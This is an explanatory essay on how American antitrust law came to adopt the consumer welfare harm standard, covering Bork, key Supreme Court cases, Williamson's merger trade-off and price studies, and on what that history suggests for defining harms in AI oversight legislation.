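# What antitrust's choice of a harm standard teaches about defining harms for AI oversight

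## What is a harm standard, and why compare antitrust with AI oversight?

A harm standard is the test a court or agency uses to decide which effects count as injury when it judges whether conduct is unlawful. People have long disputed what that test should be in American antitrust law, which covers monopolies, cartels and mergers. Starting in the late 1970s, courts came to focus mainly on losses to buyers, and critics have since pressed for broader tests. Legislators writing laws on artificial intelligence now face a similar choice about which harms to name, how large they must be, and who must prove them.

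Suppose two supermarket chains merge. Over the next few years, prices in their towns rise by less than one per cent and several hundred small grocers close. Whether the merger is unlawful depends on which of these effects counts as harm. The consumer welfare standard is an antitrust test that defines harm as harm to buyers, chiefly through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. A court applying it would weigh the price rise, but would consider the closures only to the extent that they left buyers worse off. If the price rise were too small to matter, or too small for economists to distinguish from ordinary changes in food prices, the court would allow the merger. A court that treated the loss of independent businesses as a harm in itself could block the merger regardless of what happened to prices.

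The conflict is sharper if prices fall. *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2026) describes a firm that excludes its rivals and reduces competition, yet can show that its output rose and its price dropped. Under the consumer welfare standard, the firm may escape liability because of that showing. Under the protection-of-competition standard, it would lose regardless of its prices, because damage to rivalry is enough without proof of the final effect on buyers.

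Such clear-cut cases are uncommon. Glick and colleagues warn that the choice of standard typically does not determine the outcome, because one can argue for strict or lenient enforcement under either. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, sees more at stake, arguing that the future of antitrust depends on who wins a battle between the economic approach and an "antimonopoly movement" worried about the political influence of large firms. The two views can be reconciled, because a harm standard determines what evidence is relevant and what a party has to prove, which matters most where proof is hard to get.

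### Goals, standards, rules, triggers and remedies

Arguments about harm often confuse several distinct concepts, which traffic law can illustrate. The goal of traffic law is to reduce deaths and injuries without bringing traffic to a halt. The harm standard determines which injuries a victim can complain of. It might include a broken leg or a dented car, but not the fright of a pedestrian whom the car missed. The duty to drive with reasonable care is an open-ended test of conduct, while a speed limit is a specific rule that a driver can break without hurting anybody. A trigger for coverage determines who is subject to the law, such as anyone driving a motor vehicle on a public road. The remedy is what follows a violation, such as a fine, damages or the loss of a licence.

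Lawyers use "standard" for any open-ended norm, as opposed to a rule. *Conceptual Frameworks to Guide When to Replace Competition Law with Rules* (Yoo, 2024) illustrates the difference with reasonable care and a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A harm standard is narrower. It defines only which effects count, and it can underlie either a flat rule or an open inquiry. Antitrust uses both flat rules and open inquiries. Its default is the rule of reason, a case-by-case inquiry in which the challenger must prove harm and the defendant can justify it. For a few practices, such as price fixing among competitors, courts instead apply a per se rule, which prohibits the practice without proof of harm in the particular case. Yoo explains that the Supreme Court allows a per se rule only after courts have had considerable experience with a practice and can predict that it would fail the full inquiry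 almost every time.

Harm alone is not enough for a violation, either. A monopolist's high prices injure buyers, but since the *Alcoa* decision of 1945 the law has required exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power. Glick and colleagues use this to show that even the consumer welfare standard never turned antitrust into a general ban on making consumers worse off. They add that in an industry where large scale lowers costs, a new competitor can leave consumers worse off by splitting the market, yet nobody thinks entering a market should be illegal.

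The choice between a rule and an open standard is partly a choice about when to work out the details. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules typically take more work to write than standards but less work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later reviews what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Yoo adds that a rule saves more effort the more often officials apply it. Rules work badly where conduct varies widely or technology keeps changing, because someone has to keep rewriting them and any line will misclassify some people. A voting age of 18, for example, excludes 17-year-olds who are no different from many voters. AI therefore seems poorly suited to rules. But an open standard would also be hard to apply to AI, because judges have few earlier cases to guide them and would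 have to work out its meaning afresh in each dispute.

A different problem with triggers is that people can settle what a law covers without deciding which harms it is for. For example, California's S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, determined which models it covered partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Training compute is a proxy, something easy to observe that the law uses in place of the harm itself. As *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts, an early version also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model above the compute threshold, but political pressure had led to that clause's removal by the summer of 2024. In his veto message, Newsom then warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and would not be covered.

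### The antitrust statutes and their enforcers

Three federal statutes form the core of American antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce it, describes them in its public guide. The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws monopolization, attempts to monopolize, and every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the ban on restraints would forbid two people to form a partnership, but the Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a ...". The Federal Trade Commission Act, also of 1914, created the agency and bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Neither prices nor small shops appear in any of these phrases. The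 FTC explains that Congress wrote in general terms and left the courts to decide which practices are illegal on the facts of each case. Most of the argument over what counts as harm has therefore taken place among judges, enforcers and scholars.

The agency says the laws aim "to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers". Supporters of either standard could accept this aim, but one side would stress the process of competition and the other the benefit to consumers. People who agree on a law's goal can therefore still disagree about its harm standard.

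The FTC shares federal enforcement with the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, and it mostly reserves them for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC can try a case before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the Commission itself and then to the federal courts. It can also ask a federal court to pause a merger while that case is pending. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC, and the Clayton Act lets them claim three times their damages. Nearly all of these cases can end up before a judge with no special training in economics, and this has shaped which harm standards are workable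 in antitrust.

### AI oversight before and after the harm

AI oversight is younger and more scattered. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the available measures by timing. Licensing and testing before release aim to prevent harm, while incident reports and orders to take down content respond to it. Liability in the courts does some of both, because it compensates victims and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

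Prevention is most valuable, they argue, when nobody can reverse the harm, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and may restrict too much. Waiting lets a legal system learn from real injuries, but people are injured in the meantime. Under preventive rules, developers pay for compliance first and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss until a court compensates them, if one ever does.

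Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability after harm occurs and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. For the most capable AI models, these considerations seem to conflict. Developers know their own systems better than officials do, which is a reason to let them choose their own precautions and hold them liable afterwards. But a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, which is a reason for rules in advance, because a firm has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond the amount that would take everything it has.

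Most writing on responsible AI has focused on preventing harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because some harms emerge only when people use a system in the real world. It cites the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as a sign that legislators have noticed the gap, and also cites a proposed AI Liability Directive that the EU never adopted.

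In the United States, several bodies do this work. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and impose civil penalties on those that don't. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws define them by the computation used in training.) A White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government blocking power, the legal authority to stop the release or use of an AI model. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release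 of an advanced model. Courts hear claims after release, including suits by families who allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. The FTC also has an inquiry into seven chatbot companies.

A harm standard can be applied before or after harm occurs. Beforehand, the law has to specify how likely and how large a predicted harm must be before anyone can act on it. Afterwards, the dispute shifts to what caused the injury. Antitrust law mostly applies after the fact, but merger review is a large exception. Since 1976, companies planning large mergers have had to notify the government in advance, and the agencies then try to predict the merger's effects. Merger review is probably the part of antitrust most similar to a decision to block an AI model.

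### Measurability, administrability and capture

A harm can be real and serious but still be a poor basis for a law. Three tests help show which harms are suitable.

A harm is measurable if people can estimate it from evidence by a method that others can check. Prices are fairly easy to measure, since sales records exist and two economists can run the same figures. Psychological harm from chatbots is harder to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that it is easy to mistake heavy use for clinical addiction, or the reverse, and that the platforms under suspicion often hold the only data on how people use them.

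A test is administrable if courts and agencies can apply it consistently, at reasonable cost, with the evidence they can get. A test based on a measurable harm may still not be administrable, because a research team with five years of data may be able to estimate an effect that a judge with three weeks of conflicting expert testimony cannot. Yoo cites the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, about a telephone company's dealings with its rivals, in which the Court warned against giving judges tasks beyond their practical ability to control. Setting a fair price for access to a network is such a task, because costs and demand keep changing and somebody has to keep adjusting the terms. The Court had already seen this problem in a dispute over a railway terminal, which came before it three times because of continuing disagreements over price.

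Capture occurs when a rule or its enforcement comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) holds that AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. It describes large firms promoting their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different systems or less money will struggle to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds such political pressures worst where a central body regulates a general-purpose technology, and proposes competing private regulators as a partial remedy. Capture is also the hardest of these problems to detect, since a rule that suits the biggest companies may still be a good rule. Usually the most one can do is compare how easily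 regulated firms could bend each definition of harm in their favour.

### Grounds for the comparison

Antitrust and AI oversight both deal with powerful firms, and in both, legislatures often write broad terms and leave others to define them. The 1890 antitrust statute used "restraint of trade". Colorado's AI Act of 2024 asked developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies.

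In both fields, the parties also end up arguing about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A merger harms buyers only if they pay more than they would have without it. A chatbot has harmed a teenager only if the teenager would have been better off without it, which is hard to establish because so many other things affect a teenager's state of mind. If criminals use a model to plan a cyberattack, the model's contribution depends on how far they would have got with a search engine and more time. Antitrust lawyers have argued about such counterfactuals for more than a century, and have tried both narrow and broad harm standards. AI law has no such record yet. The two fields are only partly alike, if only because a court can break up a bad merger, while some harms from AI, such as deaths, are irreversible.

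Few publications directly compare antitrust with AI oversight. Work that covers both mostly applies antitrust law to AI companies. For example, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines whether competing labs may cooperate on safety. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, does draw on antitrust's record, but its lesson is about competition in the AI market. It finds that the authorities already have the powers they need and may be reluctant to go beyond existing precedent. Writers looking for historical models for AI safety have also used other cases, such as exploding boilers and tainted meat. An inference from antitrust's harm standard to one for AI therefore has little published authority behind it and depends on the argument given for it.

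## How did consumer welfare become the antitrust standard?

Until the 1970s, American courts thought antitrust law was meant to keep prices low, help small firms survive, and stop economic power from concentrating in a few hands. They seldom explained which purpose should prevail when two conflicted, and critics eventually made that omission their main argument for having a single purpose.

### Several goals at once

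Congress strengthened the Clayton Act's ban on harmful mergers in 1950, and the U.S. Supreme Court first examined the new wording closely in *Brown Shoe* (1962). Brown, a shoe manufacturer that also owned shops, had bought Kinney, a chain of shoe shops. The Court found "no unmistakably clear indication" of the precise standards Congress wanted judges to apply. It did find that Congress was mainly worried about the growing concentration of the economy, and that it also wanted to keep industry under local control and protect small businesses.

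The Brown Shoe opinion supports two readings of what Congress wanted to protect. In one passage, the Court wrote that Congress was concerned with protecting "competition, not competitors". In another, it told judges to consider a merger's effect on "the economic way of life sought to be preserved by Congress". It later added that Congress had accepted the possibility that fragmented industries might sometimes mean higher costs and prices. The Court upheld an order that Brown give up Kinney.

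Four years later, in *Von's Grocery* (1966), the Court went further. Two largely family-owned supermarket chains in Los Angeles had merged, giving them 7.5 per cent of the area's grocery sales. The trial judge saw no reasonable probability of harm to competition. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion reversed that judgment without examining the merger's effect on grocery prices. It stressed that the number of single-store grocery owners in the area had fallen from 5,365 in 1950 to 3,818 in 1961. Black wrote that the basic purpose of the 1950 law was to prevent concentration by "keeping a large number of small competitors in business".

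Justice Potter Stewart dissented, writing that the only consistency he could find in the Court's merger decisions was that "the Government always wins". He disputed the link between this merger and the supposed harm. None of the acquisitions that the majority listed involved a firm with only one store, so the list could not explain why single-store owners were disappearing. Stewart thought cars and supermarkets had made many of their shops obsolete. Counting owners also understated competition, since the leading chain's share had fallen from 14 to 8 per cent in ten years and 173 new chains had appeared between 1953 and 1962.

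Once the government had sued, a company could predict the result fairly well, despite the common complaint that the cases were unpredictable. It was harder to tell which mergers the government would challenge, or which of the law's goals would decide the case. *The Crisis in Antitrust* (1965), by Robert Bork and Ward Bowman of Yale Law School, had already criticized these conflicting goals. They accused the law of wavering between preserving competition and protecting competitors from more efficient rivals, as Hovenkamp (2018) recounts in *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement?* Sensible rules against price fixing therefore stood beside decisions that condemned mergers simply because they cut costs.

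The Justice Department tried to make at least its own decisions more predictable. In 1968 Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who ran its Antitrust Division, issued merger guidelines listing the market shares that would normally lead to a lawsuit. If the four largest firms held three-quarters of a market, for instance, the department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 4 per cent each. The guidelines helped companies plan, but they did not settle what the courts should count as harm.

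### Chicago and Harvard

The Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, used basic price theory to ask whether practices courts condemned hurt anybody. In 1956 Aaron Director, an economist at the university's law school, and Edward Levi, its dean, published an early statement of this approach, *Law and the Future: Trade Regulation*. Courts had assumed that a company with one monopoly could use it to get a second, for example by refusing to sell a machine unless the customer also bought supplies for it. Director and Levi doubted this was so easy, because the company would have to give up some profit from its first monopoly.

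Suppose a food canner would pay at most $1,000 a month for a patented salting machine. If the machine's owner makes the canner overpay by $100 a month for salt, the canner will pay only $900 for the machine. The owner gains nothing by moving the charge from one product to the other, so the practice probably has some other purpose, which may be harmless. Later economists found conditions in which such tactics do shut out rivals. But after Director and Levi, anyone challenging a restriction had to explain how it would make the company more powerful than it already was.

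Bork, who had trained at Chicago, turned this scepticism into a claim about what the law meant. In *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966), he argued from the debates in Congress that courts should apply only one value, "consumer welfare". Judge Learned Hand's *Alcoa* opinion of 1945 had said that Congress partly wanted to relieve "the helplessness of the individual" before great concentrations of capital. Bork objected that Hand never explained what this helplessness was or who suffered from it, and gave no way to predict when it would outweigh the interests of consumers.

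Bork's evidence came partly from what legislators said and partly from the rules they expected. Several said they wanted to protect consumers. Legislators also expected a flat ban on cartels, so judges could not allow a cartel because it kept small firms alive. They were willing to allow a monopoly won through superior efficiency, even though such a monopoly also ruins small rivals. Those who wanted to protect farmers and unions mostly proposed exempting them entirely, and nobody suggested that courts should weigh farmers' interests against consumers'.

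Bork acknowledged that many legislators also cared about small businesses, but he argued that Congress meant consumer welfare to prevail whenever the two conflicted. If so, other values could never change the result of a case, and a judge who considered them could only make mistakes. The logic is sound, but it depends on consumer welfare always taking priority. If Congress wanted small businesses to prevail even occasionally, judges would have to weigh the two.

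In 1978 Bork brought his arguments together in a book, *The Antitrust Paradox: A Policy at War with Itself*. He argued that cartels and mergers that created monopolies should remain illegal, but that courts were often protecting inefficient firms at consumers' expense. He also redefined competition, for antitrust purposes, as "any state of affairs in which consumer welfare cannot be increased by judicial decree" (quoted in Orbach 2010, *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox*). Under that definition, a court cannot protect competition at consumers' expense, because whatever is best for consumers counts as competition.

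Harvard scholars came to favour narrower rules for a different reason. By the 1970s Turner and a colleague, Phillip Areeda, were mainly concerned with what a court could do reliably. In 1975 they proposed a test for predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive out rivals. In theory, the best sign is a price below marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts rarely show that figure, so Areeda and Turner suggested average variable cost, which a court can work out from ordinary business records. Such a test may miss some predatory pricing, but companies can follow it and judges can apply it.

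The Harvard argument does not depend on Bork's history. Someone who thought Congress had wanted to protect small shops could still doubt that judges could weigh the shops' survival against lower prices. Ginsburg (2022), a federal appeals judge who defends the standard in *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, lists Areeda with Director, Richard Posner and Bork among those who laid its foundations. Posner, another leading Chicago figure, had argued *Von's Grocery* for the government in 1966, with Turner's name on the brief.

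### The phrase enters the law

Sylvania, a television manufacturer, allowed its franchised dealers to sell its sets only from approved locations. When a San Francisco dealer called Continental wanted to sell them in Sacramento too, the dispute went to court. A 1967 Supreme Court decision had made restrictions like Sylvania's illegal per se. The federal appeals court nevertheless refused to condemn them automatically because, it said, the Sherman Act's goal was "the promotion of consumer welfare". The court cited Bork's 1966 article, according to The Sling, an antitrust commentary site.

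In *GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court abandoned its ten-year-old per se ban on manufacturers limiting where dealers can sell, and began judging such limits under the rule of reason. These limits reduce competition among a brand's dealers, but they may help the brand compete with others, because a dealer protected from a neighbour's discounts has more reason to spend money on advertising and repairs. In a footnote, the Court accepted that competition has social and political advantages, but warned that a policy divorced from market considerations would lack any objective benchmark. Ginsburg counts about half a dozen precedents that the Court has overruled as it adopted and applied the new approach. By 2007, it had replaced every remaining per se ban on restrictions between manufacturers and their dealers with the rule of reason, including the ban on setting minimum resale prices.

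The Supreme Court quoted Bork in *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp.* (1979). Kathleen Reiter had bought a hearing aid and accused the manufacturers of fixing prices. The Clayton Act allows people to sue over injuries to their "business or property", and the manufacturers argued that a shopper who had only paid too much had suffered neither. The Court sided with Reiter, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in its opinion that Congress had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", a phrase from Bork's book of the year before.

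The case was about who can sue, as indicated by the title of a 1980 law review comment on it, *Consumer Standing in Antitrust Actions*. Nobody asked the Court to choose between shoppers and small businesses, and the decision allowed more lawsuits. The Sling questions whether Burger's full paragraph adopts Bork's theory. Later courts nonetheless treated the sentence as a statement of antitrust's purpose. Orbach observes that they did so without analysing what "consumer welfare" meant.

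The new approach was already visible in the Court's other decisions. Soon after a 1982 Supreme Court decision, Gerhart, a law professor at Ohio State, listed six antitrust rulings from 1975 to 1980 and described the law as largely following Chicago scholars such as Bork and Posner. In 1984 the Court struck down restrictions on televised college football, explaining that a restraint conflicts with the law's fundamental goal if it makes consumers' preferences matter less to price and output.

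The enforcement agencies changed too. William Baxter, whom Ginsburg also counts among the standard's founders, took over the Antitrust Division in 1981 and dropped its list of nine forbidden practices in patent licensing. The following year the division replaced Turner's merger guidelines with new ones centred on market power, the ability of firms "profitably to maintain prices above competitive levels". Officials were to decide which products competed with each other by asking whether a company that controlled all of them could profit from a small but lasting price rise. They then measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market of ten equal firms scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The department was unlikely to object to a merger if the market scored below 1,000.

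According to Justice Byron White's concurring opinion in *Von's Grocery*, the two merging chains had 4.7 and 4.2 per cent of the market in 1958, and the largest chain had 8 per cent. The merged firm would therefore have been the largest, and with no share above its 8.9 per cent, the index could not have exceeded 8.9 times 100, or 890. If Los Angeles was a single market, the merger that the Supreme Court condemned in 1966 would probably not have led to a lawsuit in 1982.

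### What Bork meant by "consumer"

When Bork wrote about consumer welfare, he usually reasoned from total surplus, although the phrase suggests a concern with buyers alone. Economists measure buyers' gains as consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, added up over all buyers. Total surplus also includes sellers' profits. Hovenkamp gives the example of a practice that earns sellers $100 and costs buyers $60. Bork would have called this an improvement in consumer welfare, because he counted suppliers as consumers too.

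Glick and colleagues read Bork differently and find his definitions hard to pin down. In one chapter of his 1978 book, consumer welfare is "merely another term for the wealth of the nation". In the next, it seems to mean consumer and producer surplus together, or possibly consumer surplus alone. They report that the consensus favours consumer surplus, but that is hard to reconcile with how Bork treated mergers. He would allow a merger that raised prices if it saved more in costs than the economy lost through reduced sales, even if the company kept all the savings.

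*The Tempting of Antitrust* (Crane, 2014) lists among the leading criticisms of Bork that he moved from consumer welfare to total welfare without changing the label, which critics have suspected was a trick. Whatever his intentions, officials also confused the two. Charles Rule, who had run the Antitrust Division under President Reagan, told a federal commission in 2005 that they were "just two different labels for the same concept" (quoted in Orbach).

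Two judges who define consumer welfare differently could reach opposite results when a merger raises prices but lowers costs. Bork did not expect courts to weigh these effects in each case because he thought the calculations were too difficult. He wanted courts to presume that a practice was efficient even if it created market power, which Hovenkamp describes as one of the most controversial parts of his approach. According to Hovenkamp, "consumer welfare" as properly used today covers only the welfare of consumers as consumers.

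### The argument over 1890

If Bork was right that Congress intended the Sherman Act to promote consumer welfare, judges who dropped the other goals were only carrying out that intent. But Grandy (1993), in *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act*, reviewed the same debates and concluded that, if anything, Congress had rejected consumer welfare.

Senator John Sherman's early drafts banned arrangements that tended to "advance the cost to the consumer". Similar words survived in every version of his bill until the end of March 1890, when the Senate voted to send it to the Judiciary Committee. Just before that vote, Senator Orville Platt said he was sick of the idea that lower prices were always better for the country. Within a week, the committee returned a new text that dropped the words about consumers' costs, along with a provision that let consumers sue over price increases, and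 added the phrase "restraint of trade". Grandy points out that in the common law this phrase nearly always referred to stopping someone from practising a trade, which injured producers.

Grandy also found that Bork had omitted Sherman's objection to an amendment proposed by Senator Nelson Aldrich. The amendment would have exempted combinations that lowered production costs, which is close to Bork's own view. Bork took the Senate's approval of it as a sign that senators agreed with Sherman, but Sherman had said that it "practically fritters away the substantial elements of this bill". The committee removed this amendment too.

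Other parts of the record can support either side. One senator asked whether a Kentucky cattle dealer who won the whole trade through superior skill would be committing a crime. Senator George Edmunds, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said no. Bork took this to mean that Congress approved of efficient monopolies because they help consumers. But Grandy noticed that the senators' stated reason was that the dealer had done nothing to stop others from competing.

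But Grandy's argument from the deleted words has a weakness, because the committee also removed Sherman's references to "full and free competition". If deleting a phrase means rejecting the goal, then Congress also rejected the protection of competition. Edmunds gave the Senate a simpler explanation, that the committee had chosen terms already known to the law and would leave the courts to decide how far to carry them.

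Still, Grandy's evidence refutes Bork's boldest claim, that the record offers no support for any other value. Representative William Mason told the House that no reduction in price could justify driving honest men out of business, and Bork admitted in a footnote that this did not fit his theory. Another critic, Robert Lande, accepts that Congress cared about consumers but thinks it wanted to stop monopolists from taking their money. On that view, Congress wanted to protect consumer surplus, so the sellers' $100 gain in Hovenkamp's example would not justify the buyers' $60 loss.

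A more recent defence of the standard relies much less on Bork. In *The Superiority of the Consumer Welfare Standard*, Petit and Radic (2024) argue that it would probably have emerged without him, because courts had worried about prices for centuries. In an English case about a monopoly on playing cards, which they date to 1612, the judge Edward Coke named higher prices and lower quality among the evils of monopoly. In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court listed the power to fix prices, the power to limit production and the danger of lower quality, almost the same harms the modern standard covers. Petit and Radic see the change in the 1970s as an "incremental improvement, not a coup", although they admit that the earlier cases repeatedly changed direction.

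These cases show that harm to buyers has always counted, but other harms counted too. The third harm on Coke's list was the impoverishment of people whom the monopoly pushed out of their trade. In 1897 the Supreme Court worried about the ruin of "small dealers and worthy men" even if prices fell. So consumer welfare has long been one goal of antitrust law, but courts did not make it the only goal until the 1970s.

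### One goal and a shared vocabulary

Some critics attribute the standard's success to a campaign on behalf of big business, but it also had practical appeal for judges. With one goal, a court no longer had to weigh the bankruptcy of small grocers against slightly lower food prices. Hovenkamp calls this a powerful administrative advantage, at least when the test is limited to consumers, because there is then nothing to trade off. Bork's total-surplus version lacks this advantage in principle, since courts must weigh sellers' gains against buyers' losses.

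Economics also gave courts a body of theory for predicting a practice's effects, while judges had nothing comparable for deciding how much local ownership a town needed. Petit and Radic think this need for evidence explains the standard's success better than ideology does. Because the Sherman Act's wording is so broad, requiring proof of harm to buyers helps separate dangerous agreements from ordinary ones. Supporters also credit the standard with making the law more coherent and predictable, as *The Goals of Antitrust Welfare Trumps Choice* does. Petit and Radic concede, however, that ambiguous economic evidence creates its own uncertainty.

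Finally, the standard led judges and agencies to ask similar questions. Under the 1982 guidelines, officials deciding whether to sue looked at market power, output and price, and judges following *Sylvania* looked at similar issues. A company planning a merger could have its own economists study the same issues before signing a deal.

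## What does the consumer welfare standard measure, and what does it miss?

The usual way of turning changes in price and output into gains and losses is older than Bork's book. Williamson (1968) set it out in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, after the Supreme Court had refused to count cost savings in a merger's favour. He argued that nobody can avoid weighing savings against market power, because a court that ignores the savings has decided in advance that they never matter enough.

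### One merger, two verdicts

Suppose buyers in a market purchase 60 units of a product at $40 each, and one unit fewer for every dollar the price rises, so demand is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs $40 to make, so competition has left the sellers with only a normal return. The buyer who values the product most would have paid almost $100 and so gains almost $60, while the sixtieth gains nothing. Consumer surplus is the total of these gains. On a graph they form a triangle 60 wide and 60 high, so the surplus is ½ × 60 × 60, or $1,800.

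The sellers then merge. Their cost falls to $36 and they raise the price to $44. The threat of new competitors keeps them from raising it further. Buyers now take 56 units.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $44 | +$4 |
| Cost per unit | $40 | $36 | −$4 |
| Units sold | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,800 | $1,568 | −$232 |
| Profit | $0 | $448 | +$448 |
| Total surplus | $1,800 | $2,016 | +$216 |

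A court applying the consumer welfare standard would block this merger because buyers lose $232. A court trying to maximise total surplus would allow it, even if it agreed with the first court on every figure in the table.

Most of the buyers' loss goes to the company. They pay $4 more on each of 56 units, or $224. In Williamson's basic model, this transfer is neutral because the company gains what the buyers lose. The other $8, which nobody gains, is the lost surplus on the four units that are no longer bought (½ × 4 × 4). Economists call this the deadweight loss. The company also saves $4 on each of the 56 units it still makes, another $224. Subtracting the $8 from that saving leaves the $216 gain.

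Cost savings usually win this contest because they apply to every unit still sold, while the deadweight loss comes only from the lost sales. Here a saving of 15 cents a unit would have been enough. Williamson's general condition for a merger to raise total surplus is approximately

ΔAC/AC > (k/2) × η × (ΔP/P)²

The left side is the fractional fall in average cost. On the right, ΔP/P is the fractional price rise, η is the elasticity of demand (the percentage fall in sales for each 1 per cent rise in price), and k is the pre-merger price divided by average cost. If the price starts at cost and elasticity is 2, a 4 per cent cut in costs offsets a 20 per cent price rise.

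Williamson called this model naive and listed its gaps. A growing company might achieve the same savings later without merging, while the higher price could last indefinitely. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and savings three times the deadweight loss, the merger is worthwhile only if it brings those savings forward by more than four years. A court might also care whether the money goes to buyers or shareholders. Williamson thought taxes were probably a better way to address that, but calculated that even a slight preference for buyers could sometimes reverse the result, though in the example a buyer's dollar would have to count for nearly twice a shareholder's.

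The assumption that the market starts out perfectly competitive matters more. Hovenkamp, in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019), objects that the mergers officials challenge are mostly in markets where prices are already well above cost. Suppose the merger in the example had raised the price from $60 to $64, with the same fall in cost from $40 to $36. Total surplus would rise by only $56, because the saving covers fewer units and each lost sale eliminates profit as well as buyers' surplus. Hovenkamp adds that rivals often raise their prices too, although only the merging companies save money. If those companies made 40 per cent of the output, total surplus would fall by about $30.

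Total surplus is also harder to measure. An economist would need to know how much the merger itself lowered costs, over how many units, and the shape of the demand curve between the old price and the new one. The consumer welfare standard only requires knowing whether price rose or output fell. Hovenkamp knows of no American court that has based a judgment on the full calculation, and can hardly find an American case where the choice of test changed the result. The tests conflict only when a merger saves a lot of money and still raises prices, but the largest savings usually come from producing more, which tends to lower prices.

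### Estimating harm to buyers

Officials reviewing a merger usually start with the market test from the 1982 guidelines, checking whether a single seller could profitably raise the price by about 5 per cent. Suppose one company sells all the canned soup in an area. It sells 1,000 cans a day at $2 each, and each can costs it $1.20, so it earns $800 a day. If it raises the price to $2.10, it earns 90 cents a can and needs to sell 889 cans to earn as much. If it would lose more than 111 sales, canned soup is too narrow a market, so the officials add the closest substitute, perhaps packet soup, and repeat the test.

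This test can go wrong when prices are already high. A monopolist has usually raised its price until a further rise would drive away too many customers, so the test can make poor substitutes look like real competition.

Economists then try to predict the merger's effect on prices. Suppose a quarter of the customers who give up one brand of soup switch to another, which makes 80 cents of profit on each can. Once one company owns both brands, it recovers an average of 20 cents on each sale the first brand loses, so raising the first brand's price costs it less than before. A merger simulation applies this logic to all the products in a market at once. It uses past sales to estimate how shoppers respond to prices, then calculates the most profitable prices under the new ownership. The result depends on the economist's assumptions about how rival companies react to each other.

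The obvious check is what happened to prices after mergers went ahead, but economists were slow to study this on any scale. Ashenfelter (2009) still found "remarkably little empirical evidence" to guide officials, three decades after courts began to favour the consumer welfare standard. Such studies also have to estimate what prices would have been without the merger, because the price of soup, for example, might have risen anyway if its ingredients became more expensive.

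*Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) uses checkout records from tens of thousands of American shops to study mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. It includes every large deal that met its criteria, whereas other studies had often picked mergers that were in the news or had convenient data. It compares the price of the same product in the same area before and after each merger, allowing for seasons and for each brand's earlier price trend. For most of the mergers, it also compares these prices with those in areas where the merging companies sold almost nothing.

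The final version of the study, which appeared in 2026, covers 47 deals and 129 product markets, according to the Kogod School of Business, where Stillerman teaches. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that the average price effect was between a fall of 0.6 per cent and a rise of 1.0 per cent, depending on the method. The effects varied widely between mergers, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Their 2023 draft had reported an average rise of 1.5 per cent. So even with very detailed price records, the estimate depended partly on the researchers' choices.

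The study also estimated that the agencies behave as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 4.8 to 6.3 per cent. In principle, the consumer welfare standard makes no exception for smaller rises, but forecasts are uncertain and agencies have limited staff. According to the study, a lower threshold would stop more harmful mergers and block few that lower prices, but would greatly increase the agencies' workload. A price rise of less than one per cent, like the one in the supermarket merger at the start, would probably go unnoticed.

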